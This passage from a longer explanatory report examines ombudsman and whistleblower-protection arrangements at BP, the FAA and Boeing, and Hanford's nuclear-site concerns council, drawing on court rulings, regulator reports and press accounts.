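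| Category of concern from Alaska | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, intimidation, retaliation and discrimination | 35 | 31% |
| Personal safety | 25 | 22% |
| Process safety | 20 | 18% |
| Human resources | 11 | 10% |
| Material condition | 9 | 8% |
| Industrial safety | 5 | 4% |
| Leadership | 4 | 4% |
| Environmental | 3 | 3% |

The 35 complaints in the letter are about how managers and colleagues treated people, although CNN reported them as complaints about serious safety problems. Sporkin wrote that retaliation by contractors was the largest category. The office had recommended that BP address the problem across the company, and was still discussing this with BP more than three years after the office opened.

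By October 2010 the total had reached 252, with 148 from Alaska. The yearly number almost quadrupled between the office's opening and 2009, and rose by two-thirds in 2009 alone. The near-quadrupling probably exaggerates the growth, because the office opened in September 2006 and its first calendar year lasted only four months. Cases raised through OpenTalk, BP's internal reporting line for its staff worldwide, fell from 925 in 2008 to 874 in 2009. The rise in cases at the ombudsman's office could mean that workers faced more danger or that they trusted the office more.

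Neither BP nor the ombudsman's office appears to have published the share of complaints that the office substantiated. Without that figure, or a count of workers who got their jobs back, outsiders can judge the office only by individual cases.

Sporkin cited the case of a high-pressure gas line near workers' housing on the North Slope as a success. According to the letter, a worker reported in the summer of 2008 that BP had put off an internal inspection of the line. The office intervened, BP tested and repaired risky sections over the winter, and the full inspection went ahead in 2009.

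Paul Flaherty, an outside investigator who had taken confidential reports from Alaska workers since 2002, gave Leopold a different account. Stuart Sneed, a contract technician, had reported corrosion on the line in late 2005. Flaherty confirmed it, told BP, and checked on progress about every six months. When little had changed by the spring of 2008, Flaherty took the matter to Sporkin, and they classed it as level 1. Flaherty told Sporkin the letter was wrong, but an investigator for the congressional committee said Sporkin never sent a correction.

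The letter therefore left out more than two years in which BP knew of the danger and did little. But Flaherty also said that Malone took the problem seriously only because Sporkin got involved. On this account, the office had influence through its access to BP America's chairman.

The office also took up cuts to BP's Alaska budget, which had fallen from $1.3 billion in 2008 to $1 billion for 2010. Several workers told the ombudsman that the cuts could endanger safety, and Sporkin called this the most pressing issue at the time. After discussions with the office, BP reviewed the cuts facility by facility and, according to Sporkin, increased funding for projects. More than a dozen employees and senior officials told Leopold that BP had not increased the funding.

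### The Abbott case

Kenneth Abbott's case can be followed in more detail because the office's letter closing it is public. Abbott worked for BP from August 2008 to February 2009 through a staffing firm, Swift Technical, handling engineering documents for Atlantis, a floating oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico. He first complained to the ombudsman that BP had broken his contract and dismissed him for defending a woman who had allegedly been harassed. In March he added that Atlantis was operating without certain "as-built" drawings, which record equipment as it was installed.

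More than a year later, the BP Office of the Ombudsman (2010) gave its conclusions in a letter dated April 13, 2010, and signed by Garde. The office confirmed Abbott's claim that the project had not followed its own execution plan, and said that BP had dealt with this in a "Management of Change" document. It added that the plan was internal and that no regulation required BP to follow it.

The change document, which the federal offshore regulator later published, shows that "dealt with" meant BP had changed its plan to match its practice. Dated April 24, 2009, it acknowledged that BP had not given the platform's operators the complete set of subsea documents the project had intended to hand over, and proposed to "formalize the existing process" of handing over papers as they were finished. This may have been reasonable, since engineers were still replacing equipment on the seabed, but Abbott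 could easily have read the letter to mean that BP had completed the missing paperwork.

The office rejected Abbott's claim of retaliation. It said his contract had always been for six months and it had seen no evidence that his manager meant to extend it. It wrote that his raising the document problems "was not a driver for any action against you", partly because other people had raised them before he arrived and after he left. The office did not say in its letter whether it had applied the contributing-factor test or a stricter one. It also did not mention the colleague Abbott said he had defended, although he had originally complained of retaliation for defending that colleague.

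The office also told Abbott that it had not comprehensively audited the Atlantis documents. It had recommended that BP make sure contractors knew how long their contracts would last, and that it make several other changes, which the letter does not name. The office had "not yet been briefed" on BP's response. Abbott had received a briefing on the investigation but could not have the report, because the office did not give its reports to complainants.

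One week after the letter, BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out, killing 11 people, and Abbott's claims attracted national attention. BP (2010) said on May 16 that the ombudsman's review had concerned filing procedures and "had no bearing on operating or regulatory issues". The statement fairly described what the office had examined, but it was weak evidence that the platform was safe. The office had not audited the drawings, and outsiders could not read its report to check how thorough the review had been.

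### What the regulator and the courts found

In a much broader investigation, the regulator's engineers reviewed more than 3,400 drawings and related documents and interviewed 29 BP employees and contractors. *BP's Atlantis Oil and Gas Production Platform* (BOEMRE, 2011) concluded that Abbott's central allegation, that operators lacked drawings approved by engineers, was "without merit". BP's document database was disorganized and confusingly labeled, but the operators had relied on separate handover packages that BP had compiled before production began.

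One of Abbott's best pieces of evidence was an email in which his predecessor warned that inaccurate drawings could lead to "catastrophic Operator errors". The predecessor told investigators that he had exaggerated to win more time for an overworked team, and that he had never believed the operators lacked critical documents. Witnesses still working in the industry had reasons to play down such a warning, but the investigators also checked the handover packages.

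BOEMRE did find one violation, BP's failure to file drawings of changes to parts of the production safety system. BP submitted the drawings in October 2010 after the agency issued a notice. The agency found the violation because it looked beyond Abbott's complaint, while the ombudsman's office had examined only the issue he raised.

Some of the agency's engineers objected to the investigation. In its early months they worked at BP's Houston headquarters, where BP employees came into their room and asked about their progress, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *BP Atlantis* (2013). The structural engineers also believed that the rules on approved drawings covered subsea equipment, while the production engineers and the agency's managers did not. The inspector general did not substantiate a complaint that the investigation was flawed, but found that the agency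 had deliberately kept it narrow and that the disagreement remained unresolved.

Abbott had meanwhile sued BP under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue for fraud on the government's behalf. In *Abbott, et al. v. BP Exploration and Production Inc et al*, the trial judge, Hughes (2014), ruled for BP and accused Abbott of misrepresenting the ombudsman's letter. Hughes wrote that BP had fixed the paperwork problem before Abbott complained. The letter does not say this, and the change document is dated the month after Abbott's email about the drawings.

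The appeals court affirmed the ruling on narrower grounds. Judge Haynes (2017) reasoned in *Abbott v. BP Exploration & Production* that the government had investigated the allegations at length and then let Atlantis keep operating. The judge took this as strong evidence that the disputed requirements were not "material", meaning important enough to affect the government's decision to pay or give up money, so the fraud claim failed.

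The later findings support what the ombudsman's office concluded about the condition of the documents, and they reject the more alarming claims that Abbott took to Congress. They do not test the office's finding on retaliation, because the lawsuit concerned fraud and offshore safety, and neither the courts nor the regulator decided why Abbott's job had ended.

### Stuart Sneed and the Acuren workers

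Sneed, who had reported the corroded gas line, fared better than Abbott in the investigation but worse afterward. He worked for Acuren, which inspected BP's Alaska pipelines under contract. Garde and Flaherty investigated his claims that Acuren had retaliated against him and that technicians had falsified inspection data. Their joint 2006 report substantiated both claims, according to Leopold's second article, *Employees* (October 2010).

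Acuren fired Sneed in 2007 for a safety violation that Leopold calls bogus. Sneed fought the dismissal in an expensive legal case and lost. Flaherty said in 2010 that the industry had blacklisted Sneed, who had not worked since. Sneed believed BP had passively supported Acuren by doing nothing to help him. As Acuren's customer, BP could have put pressure on the company, but the ombudsman's office could only recommend that it do so. Flaherty feared that other workers who knew what had happened to Sneed would keep quiet.

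By 2010 other Acuren workers were complaining to Leopold that the office had left their concerns untouched for months and had not returned their calls. One said at least 18 legitimate concerns were sitting in a pile. Some of the concerns were about pressure on technicians to alter corrosion readings after an inspection, which could hide the need for repairs.

Their most serious accusation was that Garde had given BP and Acuren managers a spreadsheet of every concern Acuren staff had raised since 2007, including some names. Workers said the head of Acuren's Alaska operations read from it at meetings, claimed to know who had complained, and called their charges false. Leopold saw a copy of the spreadsheet, but the account of how it reached Acuren comes mainly from anonymous workers.

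Garde declined to comment to Leopold. In a letter of July 9, 2010, which Acuren mailed to all its employees, Garde wrote that the office took confidentiality "very seriously" and consulted workers before doing anything that might identify them. Garde added that colleagues may guess who has complained when a worker has already raised the same issue internally. Garde looked into the accusation and found it had no merit. BP said the office had investigated, was investigating or would investigate every concern, and that BP and the office had told Acuren to improve its own system for handling concerns.

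The evidence does not show who leaked the spreadsheet. But Garde should not have investigated an accusation against herself, and no independent inquiry seems to have followed. The Acuren workers could have appealed only to BP, whereas a parliament can at least examine the conduct of its own ombudsman.

### Too close to BP, or too far from it

Flaherty left in August 2010, citing "significant differences" with BP's senior management and people in the ombudsman's office. He wrote that ombudsman programmes need complete independence to protect workers' identities. Jeanne Pascal, a former Environmental Protection Agency lawyer who had spent a decade on BP cases, then withdrew her support for the office. She told Sporkin that BP's management was directing it too closely. Marc Kovac, a mechanic with more than 30 years on the North Slope, thought Sporkin was genuinely concerned but that the office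 seemed to exist to protect BP's finances.

BP's management wanted to get rid of the office. Pascal said that in February 2010, during talks over whether BP could keep its federal contracts, the company mainly wanted to replace Sporkin's office with a BP employee so that it could control what the government learned. Bart Stupak, the congressman who led the House investigations of BP, said that McKay had told him of plans to close the office. Two BP officials in Alaska, speaking anonymously, linked Malone's retirement in early 2009 partly to disputes with senior executives over his support for the office.

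A BP spokesman replied that the office had always been temporary and that the company had planned to move its work into OpenTalk once internal procedures were "sufficiently robust". According to Stupak's chief of staff, Scott Schloegel, McKay believed that people should trust managers enough to report problems to them. Schloegel answered that a company where staff felt no fear would not need an ombudsman, and warned that closing the office would lead workers to hide their concerns. Glenn Trimmer, a union leader at Prudhoe Bay, told AP that workers were afraid to use OpenTalk and that the office had "done some good".

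Both criticisms can be true. BP funded the office for a year or two at a time, which gave the office reason to avoid antagonizing the company, but it could still be inconvenient enough for BP to want to close it. The evidence that BP wanted to close it is stronger, because BP confirmed the intention and disputed only the motive. Named witnesses, including a former insider, support the charge of neglect, but the office published too little for anyone to check how typical their experiences were.

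Garde said that nobody had contacted the office about the Deepwater Horizon before the explosion, adding, "I sincerely wish someone (had called) us."

### The end of the office

Press reports in the summer and autumn of 2010 differed on how firm BP's plans to close the office were. CNN reported on July 1 that BP had been trying to shut it. BP's Alaska spokesman said later in the year that the company had not decided whether to extend the office's contract past June 2011. In October, less than two weeks after BP announced a new internal safety division in response to the Gulf disaster, the Guardian reported that the company would not extend the contract.

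The office seems to have stayed open past that deadline. Ombuds Blog's *Stanley Sporkin Answers Questions About Ombuds* (August 2011) noted that BP had apparently not closed it. The post reprinted part of a recent interview in which Sporkin, still described as BP's ombudsman, advised companies to have an ombudsman as well as a hotline. The closing date remains unclear, and BP does not appear to have announced one.

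BP could not dismiss two later overseers simply by declining to renew a contract. The company's criminal plea over the Deepwater Horizon provided for an ethics monitor, and EPA's *Administrative Agreement* with BP added an independent auditor to check that the company complied.

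## Aviation after the 737 MAX: the FAA's ombudsman and Boeing's ombudsperson

More than 1,000 employees of the aircraft maker Boeing inspect and approve the company's work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A Boeing manager who wants an aircraft delivered on schedule may therefore influence the pay and promotion of the person who decides whether it meets the rules.

After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed a law creating an ombudsman, but only for the FAA's own employees. In 2022 Boeing created a separate ombudsperson for those of its employees who do checks on the FAA's behalf, so a Boeing mechanic who does no FAA work can use neither.

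### How delegated certification works

Congress first allowed the government to delegate certification work in the 1920s. Since 2005, FAA rules have let a qualified company apply for an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which its employees make findings and issue certificates on the agency's behalf. Boeing has held one since 2009, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which Congress required after the 737 MAX crashes.

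The employees who do the checks are called unit members. Some inspect parts and finished aircraft, while others approve designs or witness tests. During this work, a unit member is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must give unit members enough authority and make sure that neither interference nor their other duties affect their decisions.

Suppose a unit member finds that a bracket on a new aircraft does not match the approved design. The unit member has to refuse to sign, and Boeing misses a delivery date. The next month, Boeing reviews the same person's pay. The unit member can see the risk even if nobody makes a threat.

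In 2025, the FAA gave Boeing back a limited power to issue airworthiness certificates, arguing that delegation would free its own inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends. The drawback is that a Boeing employee, rather than a government inspector, makes the last check on some aircraft.

### How managers put pressure on unit members

In August 2020 the FAA proposed $1.25 million in fines against Boeing, mostly for alleged violations involving Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit members. The FAA alleged that between November 2017 and July 2019 employees in two units had reported to managers who did not hold approved positions in the ODA structure. It also alleged that between September 2018 and May 2019 managers outside that structure had put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with them.

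Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) reports the FAA's allegations that managers pressed workers to inspect an aircraft that was not eligible for inspection, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them. When a unit manager filed a report of undue pressure, Boeing allegedly retaliated by refusing to interview that manager for a promotion, though the FAA considered the manager highly qualified.

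The missed interview is a kind of retaliation that is hard for a worker to prove. The manager kept the same job and pay, and an employer can nearly always say that other candidates looked stronger.

Unit members can also come under pressure from the FAA. Some told the expert panel that FAA staff had asked them for information outside their delegated duties, such as how Boeing controlled its suppliers, which in effect made them report on their employer. FAA staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled a unit member and the FAA's oversight team without consulting either.

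### The FAA's whistleblower investigation office

Congress created a whistleblower investigation office inside the FAA in 2012. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 renamed it the Office of Whistleblower Protection and Aviation Safety Investigations and added the ombudsman. The FAA still calls it the Office of Audit and Evaluation internally.

The statute, which govinfo reproduces, gives the office's director some independence. The Secretary of Transportation appoints the director for five years, and neither the Secretary nor the FAA Administrator may stop the director from assessing a complaint or reporting on it to Congress. The director can read any FAA record needed for the assessment and recommend an investigation or a correction, and the Administrator has 60 days to reply in writing. But the law does not limit the grounds on which the Secretary may remove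 the director, and it does not give the director the same access to companies' records.

The law also has a gap for industry workers. The director must take safety complaints from airline and factory workers only if their employer lacks a similar reporting process under a safety management system, a formal programme for finding and controlling hazards. Boeing launched its reporting channel, Speak Up, in 2019, and the FAA accepted the safety management system of Boeing's airliner business in 2020. Read literally, the law no longer requires the office to take complaints from workers in that business.

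In practice the office has done more than the statute requires. The FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* (2023), which covers fiscal year 2022, lists ten complaints from manufacturing workers that the office referred for investigation. In one, a unit member at an unnamed company reported interference in November 2021. The office passed it to the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, and the case was still open when the report appeared.

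### What the ombudsman may do

The ombudsman's first duty is to teach FAA employees that retaliation is illegal and explain what they can do about it. Employees can also discuss a particular allegation with the ombudsman in confidence and learn which remedies might apply. The ombudsman also helps develop training and coordinates with the agency's personnel staff and lawyers, the department's inspector general and the Office of Special Counsel. The law calls for someone who knows federal labor law and has government experience in personnel management and conflict resolution.

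Congress had tried something similar in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, which required inspectors general to designate an ombudsman to educate their agency's employees about retaliation. The Act barred these ombudsmen from acting as an employee's legal representative, agent or advocate. In 2018 Congress changed their title to the more accurate "coordinator".

The FAA's ombudsman has somewhat more to do than the inspectors general's ombudsmen had, mainly because the 2020 law provides for confidential talks about individual cases. That law does not repeat the ban on representing employees, but it gives the ombudsman no authority to represent them, investigate, recommend discipline or delay a dismissal. The FAA's web page *Office of the Whistleblower Ombudsman* refers employees to the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board for relief. Airline and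 factory workers who suffer retaliation have to use a different form.

According to the Whistleblowers Blog, an earlier bill, the FAA Accountability Enhancement Act, would have let the FAA's office investigate retaliation and recommend a range of punishments for those responsible. The office would have told Congress if the official who decided on discipline departed from that range. Under the law that passed, the office can receive retaliation claims from FAA employees, but it investigates only those that the inspector general, the Special Counsel or the FAA's own internal-affairs office delegates to it.

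### Fiscal year 2022

The FAA named its first ombudsman in August 2022, and eight employees had consulted the office by the time of the annual report. Seven of them raised concerns about retaliation. The ombudsman advised five employees to go to the Office of Special Counsel and referred one matter to the FAA's Office of Professional Responsibility. Another employee stopped replying, and the last chose to go to their own department first.

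The ombudsman guided most of these people to other offices. That can be very useful to an employee who faces several sets of forms and deadlines, but the report does not show whether any of the eight obtained relief. The FAA explains that the Office of Professional Responsibility and individual departments handle retaliation, so the whistleblower office could not say how many incidents there were or how they ended.

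The investigation side had a larger caseload, with 154 safety disclosures. It sent 35 to the FAA's safety hotline, referred 70 for investigation and decided that the other 49 needed no further investigation, for example because they duplicated earlier complaints. By the time of the report, investigators had found a violation in 15 of the 70 referred cases and none in 22. One had gone through a company's voluntary disclosure programme, and 32 were unfinished.

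| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures referred for investigation | 70 of 154 | 45% |
| Violations among all disclosures | 15 of 154 | 10% |
| Violations among referred cases | 15 of 70 | 21% |
| Violations among cases decided either way | 15 of 37 | 41% |

The 41% substantiation rate is the fairest measure of how investigators ruled in the cases they decided, but it probably overstates an industry worker's chances. All 22 cases without a violation came from industry, where the summaries show ten findings of a violation, so workers there succeeded in ten of 32 decided cases, or 31%. Four of the other findings of a violation are described in almost the same way, as FAA officials overlooking serious problems at a passenger airline, and may well concern the same events.

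The best-known figure for the office is much lower. Patrick Malone's Seattle Times article *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers* analysed the reports to Congress for 2020 to 2023 and found that 8.5% of 728 safety complaints had led to a violation finding. The office had dismissed nearly four in ten before anyone gathered facts.

The 8.5% is a share of all complaints, including duplicates and cases still open at the end of a year, so it does not mean that investigators looked into nine out of ten complaints and rejected them. It is close to the 10% in the table. The FAA also disputed parts of the analysis. According to Flying's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Many Whistleblower Complaints*, the agency said it investigated more complaints than the newspaper had claimed.

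### Fired, with "no violation"

Of the 22 cases that ended without a finding of a violation, 14 began with a complaint that described a dismissal or a forced resignation, and four more with one that described a suspension, a demotion or blacklisting. For example, an airline dispatcher reported being fired after telling the company that it was breaking an FAA rule, and a mechanic at a manufacturer reported being fired after objecting to the improper use of a rivet tool. The FAA closed both cases with the words "No violation of a regulation, order, or standard".

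Such a finding does not mean that the firing was lawful. The office sends an industry worker's complaint to the part of the FAA that oversees that kind of business. That part checks whether the company broke a safety rule, but does not determine why the company dismissed the worker. The director's authority over retaliation covers only FAA employees. The FAA directs industry workers to OSHA, which handles their retaliation complaints under the AIR21 law.

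The two questions can have different answers. If the mechanic was mistaken and the rivet tool met the manufacturer's specification, the FAA would find no violation. OSHA could still find retaliation if the supervisor fired the mechanic for calling the FAA, because AIR21 protects reports of alleged violations as well as proven ones.

An FAA finding that a safety violation occurred does not settle the whistleblower's employment claim. A training captain reported being fired for telling an airline that a colleague had overloaded an aircraft, and the FAA found a violation. The captain could use that finding as evidence at OSHA, but it did not entitle the captain to reinstatement. A worker who waits for the FAA's answer before filing with OSHA may also miss the 90-day deadline.

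Congress narrowed the gap with the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. The act lets the FAA fine companies that retaliate and has it work with the Labor Department on such cases, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Report Details FAA's Overwhelmed System for Airline Safety Whistleblowers*. A dismissed worker still needs OSHA or a court to get back pay.

### Later years

According to Malone's article, 20 FAA employees brought concerns to the ombudsman in 2022 and 2023, 16 of them about retaliation. If those totals include the first eight people, about 12 came in 2023, nine of them with retaliation claims. The ombudsman dealt with three of the 20 simply by telling them what rights they would have if they later faced retaliation.

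Reliable figures for later years are harder to find because the 2024 law abolished the office's annual report to Congress. Instead, the Transportation Department's inspector general must review the office every five years, with the first review due by May 2026. These reviews can assess the quality of investigations, which the annual counts never measured. But without the counts, nobody outside the FAA can tell from year to year whether employees are still using the ombudsman.

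### How independent the FAA's office is

The FAA's *Office of Audit and Evaluation* web page describes the office as an independent staff office that reports directly to the Administrator. Tom Devine, a lawyer at the Government Accountability Project, told Malone that the Administrator had the final word on investigations and that rulings went through the FAA's lawyers. He advises whistleblowers to avoid the office, calling it "a trap". An FAA spokesman replied that the law forbids the Administrator from blocking an investigation, and that the programme had become more independent since it left the chief counsel's office in 2012.

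Both descriptions fit the statute. The Administrator cannot stop the director from looking into a complaint, but can reject what the director recommends.

In December 2020 a Senate committee reported that the office's investigations were not necessarily independent or impartial, and the Administrator asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to examine the office. The inspector general found that its investigative practices met professional standards but that it lacked comprehensive written procedures. The office was also supposed to check hotline investigations done by other parts of the FAA, but its reviewers had kept no documents to support their conclusions. The lack of documentation matters because the hotline produced more than 5,500 referrals in fiscal 2022, far more than the whistleblower programme.

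The inspector general also found that the director still had wider duties than the 2020 law allows. The law limits the director to handling complaints and investigations, yet the report for 2022 lists Erika Vincent as both the office's acting director and its Whistleblower Ombudsman.

I think this arrangement defeats much of the purpose of having an ombudsman. An employee who spoke to the ombudsman in confidence was speaking to the head of the office that might later investigate the same complaint. On its web page, the ombudsman promises not to reveal an employee's name outside the Office of Audit and Evaluation without permission, but doesn't specify who inside the office may know it. The FAA agreed to all the inspector general's recommendations, but the audit's public listing shows two as open, including the one on the director's duties. An FAA memorandum from February 2026 shows that an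 acting director still led the office.

An FAA medical officer told the Office of Special Counsel, which is outside the FAA, that understaffing was delaying the agency's checks on medical certificates that examiners had already issued to pilots. That office referred the matter to the Transportation Department in January 2024. The department passed it to the FAA, whose own whistleblower office investigated, according to the agency's December report (FAA, 2024).

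The investigators did not substantiate the claims. They found that medical officers had been required to review less than 0.1% of the 445,613 certificates issued in 2023, according to a letter to the President from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2026). The office asked the FAA further questions in July 2025 and ultimately did not accept the agency's conclusion, as AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes* reported. By then the FAA had increased its medical officers from 52 to 78 and was processing cases more efficiently.

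The medical officer therefore formally lost the case but got much of the remedy. A count of violations would make the complaint look meritless.

Jason Brock, who worked for the FAA at an airport in Nashville, also had to take his complaint elsewhere. Brock said a supervisor had told him to install runway lights, which he was not qualified to do safely, and the FAA fired him in 2020 for refusing. The whistleblower office rejected his initial complaint. He appealed through an internal FAA programme, which he says did not have enough arbitrators to hear his case. The FAA denies this. The Merit Systems Protection Board later overturned the FAA's decision, and Brock was still fighting in federal court when Malone wrote about him in 2024.

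### Boeing's ombudsperson and the Speak Up channel

Boeing's ombudsperson serves the unit members. The FAA panel's report describes the programme as a "neutral third party to advise and assist" them with any work-related concern. In the terms used for other offices, this is an organizational ombudsman that can advise and perhaps mediate. BP's office had more power, because it could investigate a claim and report its findings to the company.

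The panel's report does not specify who the ombudsperson reports to or how many unit members have used the programme. The reporting line matters because Boeing's unit members belong to its Chief Aerospace Safety Office, inside the engineering organization. An ombudsperson who reported to that office would depend on the managers a unit member might complain about. The Aerospace Safety Committee, which Boeing's board has had since 2019, would be a better place to report because it is further from those managers.

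Any Boeing employee can use the online portal Speak Up to confidentially report concerns about safety, quality or ethics. Boeing also offers it to unit members who want to report undue pressure. A Speak Up report starts a company inquiry, but talking to the ombudsperson normally does not, so a unit member who may later need to prove that Boeing knew about a concern has good reason to report it formally as well.

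The panel found that many employees did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous and preferred to raise concerns with their managers. It received no evidence that managers systematically recorded and resolved these informal reports. Some managers with power over pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports, including those from their own part of the company.

Sam Mohawk, a quality inspector at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, alleged that the factory was losing track of substandard parts and that they might have ended up in aircraft. Mohawk's lawyer said that Boeing took months to deal with Mohawk's Speak Up report and then gave it to the managers he was complaining about. Boeing said that it had investigated twice and found no evidence of defective parts on aircraft. Even if Boeing was right about the parts, giving a complaint to the managers it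 concerns gives other inspectors a reason not to report problems.

### The 2024 expert panel

The panel that examined all this worked from March 2023 to February 2024. Its members included specialists from NASA and the FAA. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions. They also held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with people at Boeing and the FAA, from line workers to a member of Boeing's board. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

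This is by far the most thorough outside look at Boeing's unit members, but it has limits as evidence. The panel used mainly qualitative methods and rarely stated how many people reported a problem. Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some employees said its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing was on the panel. These conditions might have made employees more guarded, so the complaints they did make deserve some weight.

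The panel credited Boeing with an important change in 2021, when it moved the administration of its ODA away from the design engineers and business units. This gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them.

Even after the change, the panel wrote, retaliation remained possible, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking" (the order in which the company would send people home in a downturn). Some unit members who had raised concerns noticed that their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. Others worried about their careers.

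Part of the problem was that some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure. When Boeing audited how engineers performed their FAA duties each year, it involved the company supervisors who controlled their pay and career paths. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing those supervisors from the audit.

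The panel also asked Boeing for figures showing whether its measures to protect unit members' judgment were working. Boeing supplied none, and panel members concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the question. The finding covers Boeing's ODA measures in general, but without such figures outsiders cannot judge the ombudsperson either. The panel could compare organization charts from before and after 2021, but not the number of people who had suffered retaliation.

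One of the panel's recommendations was that every employee, whether or not they belonged to a union, should be able to dispute and resolve a concern about retaliation under clear policies and with "transparent means of adjudication". An advisory ombudsperson cannot satisfy this recommendation, because adjudication requires someone to hear both sides and decide the case. An ombudsperson can still help a unit member prepare for such a hearing, or warn senior managers that several people have complained about the same furlough list.

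The panel also proposed that Boeing create an investigation process independent enough for employees to believe it will not lead to retaliation. It said Boeing should look for improvements even when an inquiry does not substantiate a claim of interference, since a unit member and an engineer may have clashed for reasons that better procedures could fix.

### Boeing's response and the evidence since

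The panel gave Boeing six months to turn its recommendations into a plan with dates and share it with the FAA. Boeing introduced a safety and quality plan in 2024 under the FAA's oversight, and cited that plan in 2025 when the agency proposed new fines (Michigan Public, 2025). The company told the Seattle Times that it encouraged employees to report any safety concern and investigated every one. It also said that some claims by public whistleblowers had led to improvements in its factories, but that it had found none of their claims about airplane safety to be valid.

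In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. In September it proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of the listed violations concerned quality control at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. But the FAA also found that a Boeing employee outside the ODA had pressed a member of the ODA unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had already decided that the aircraft did not comply with the rules.

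That incident closely resembles the 2020 allegations, and it happened after Boeing had reorganized the unit and appointed an ombudsperson. The new structure had not stopped a colleague with a deadline from pressuring an inspector, but a single case cannot show whether such pressure has become more or less common. The incident could even be a sign of progress if the unit member felt safe enough to report it, though the FAA may have learned of it some other way.

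When the FAA restored some of Boeing's power to certify aircraft later in 2025, it said its inspectors would also observe whether Boeing employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution. Unit members can tell those inspectors about pressure, and the FAA, unlike the ombudsperson, can fine Boeing or take the delegation away.

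## Nuclear sites: Hanford's mediation council and outside oversight at Millstone

In the 1990s, two American nuclear sites gained outside bodies that did much of an ombudsman's work without the title. At Hanford, in Washington State, contractors promised in advance to carry out whatever a joint council of managers, worker advocates and neutral members agreed on. At the Millstone power station in Connecticut, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, required the owner to hire an outside monitor before it could restart the station's reactors.

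Both bodies worked alongside *employee concerns programmes*. These are offices, usually run by the employer, that take concerns outside the chain of command, investigate them and tell the worker the result. Unlike an organizational ombudsman, they make findings and keep case files. Brock (2013), in *Filling in the Holes in Whistleblower Protection Systems*, observes that many workers distrust these programmes because the employer they are complaining about controls them.

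### Who sat on the Hanford council

Hanford produced material for nuclear weapons during the Second World War and the Cold War. By the early 1990s the work had shifted to cleaning up the contaminated site, and several whistleblower cases had turned into long public fights. In 1992 Christine Gregoire, the head of Washington State's Department of Ecology, asked researchers at the University of Washington to study the problem. A mediator, Gerald Cormick, then brought the parties together to see whether the researchers' proposals could work.

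The Hanford Joint Council for Resolving Employee Concerns began in 1994. Three senior contractor managers, one former whistleblower and two neutral members sat on it, according to a University of Washington news release about the council's final report. Jonathan Brock, a professor at the university who wrote the 2013 article, chaired the council.

Its successor, the Hanford Concerns Council, had a neutral chair and gave three seats each to the company in the dispute, workers' advocacy groups and people from outside Hanford. Everyone eligible to take part in a case had to agree to a recommendation, so neither side could outvote the other. Members who had already taken a position on the case, or who might later represent a party in court, had to stay out of it.

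The participating companies and the site's main advocacy group agreed to a charter that gave the council its authority, and the US Department of Energy approved it. The charter limited the council to workplace and environmental safety and health. The council could not take cases about finances or classified information.

### How a case went through the council

A pipefitter who had refused to install a valve and was about to lose their job could have asked the council for help. The council would first decide whether the dispute fell within its scope and whether another body could handle it better. If it took the case, the pipefitter and the employer would sign an agreement to cooperate, keep the matter confidential and start no other proceedings. They would also ask any agency already dealing with the dispute to put its case on hold. The pipefitter could leave the process at any time and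 go back to that agency.

The council could then "stabilize" the dispute by having the company postpone the dismissal or a performance review, or move the pipefitter temporarily to another work area. The company normally had to suspend its own investigation, and its managers had to coordinate with the council before contacting the pipefitter about anything sensitive. A worker advocate on the council usually spoke to the pipefitter at least weekly. These measures gave the pipefitter much of what interim relief provides, but they depended on the company's agreement, not a court order.

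A small group with at least one member from each side and one neutral member read the documents and interviewed witnesses. If it needed an expert, all sides had to agree on who it would be. The group investigated the threatened dismissal and also the valve, which the Labor Department would not examine in a retaliation case. The full council then sent its recommendation to the pipefitter and the company's president. The pipefitter was free to refuse it, but the company could do so only in rare and fairly specific circumstances. According to Brock, no company or worker had ever refused a recommendation.

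Workers usually returned to their jobs, sometimes at another location or with a mentor to ease the transition. Few settlements involved money. The council could also address hazards that affected many people. In 2010 it published an independent panel's review of how the site protected workers from chemical vapours, and the waste tank contractor adopted most of the recommendations.

Like other informal talks, mediation did not by itself extend the deadline for filing a retaliation complaint, so workers were wise to file before mediation began.

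### The pipefitters' lawsuit

The valve example comes from a real Hanford dispute that ended in court. In late May 1997, five pipefitters working for a Fluor company refused to install valves on a pipeline through a nuclear waste facility because they believed the valves could not withstand the pressure. Stronger valves soon arrived, and the five installed them. A few days later, Fluor laid them off, along with two other members of the crew. Several colleagues who spoke up for them lost their jobs in 1998 and 2000.

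According to *Brundridge v. Fluor Federal Services, Inc.* (Schultheis, 2001), the first group of workers got their jobs back in March 1998 and lost them again that autumn. This is the workers' account, which the appeals court had to accept at that stage. The workers had complained to the Labor Department but dropped those claims in 2000 to sue in state court. Fluor tried and failed to move the case to federal court, and then to arbitration.

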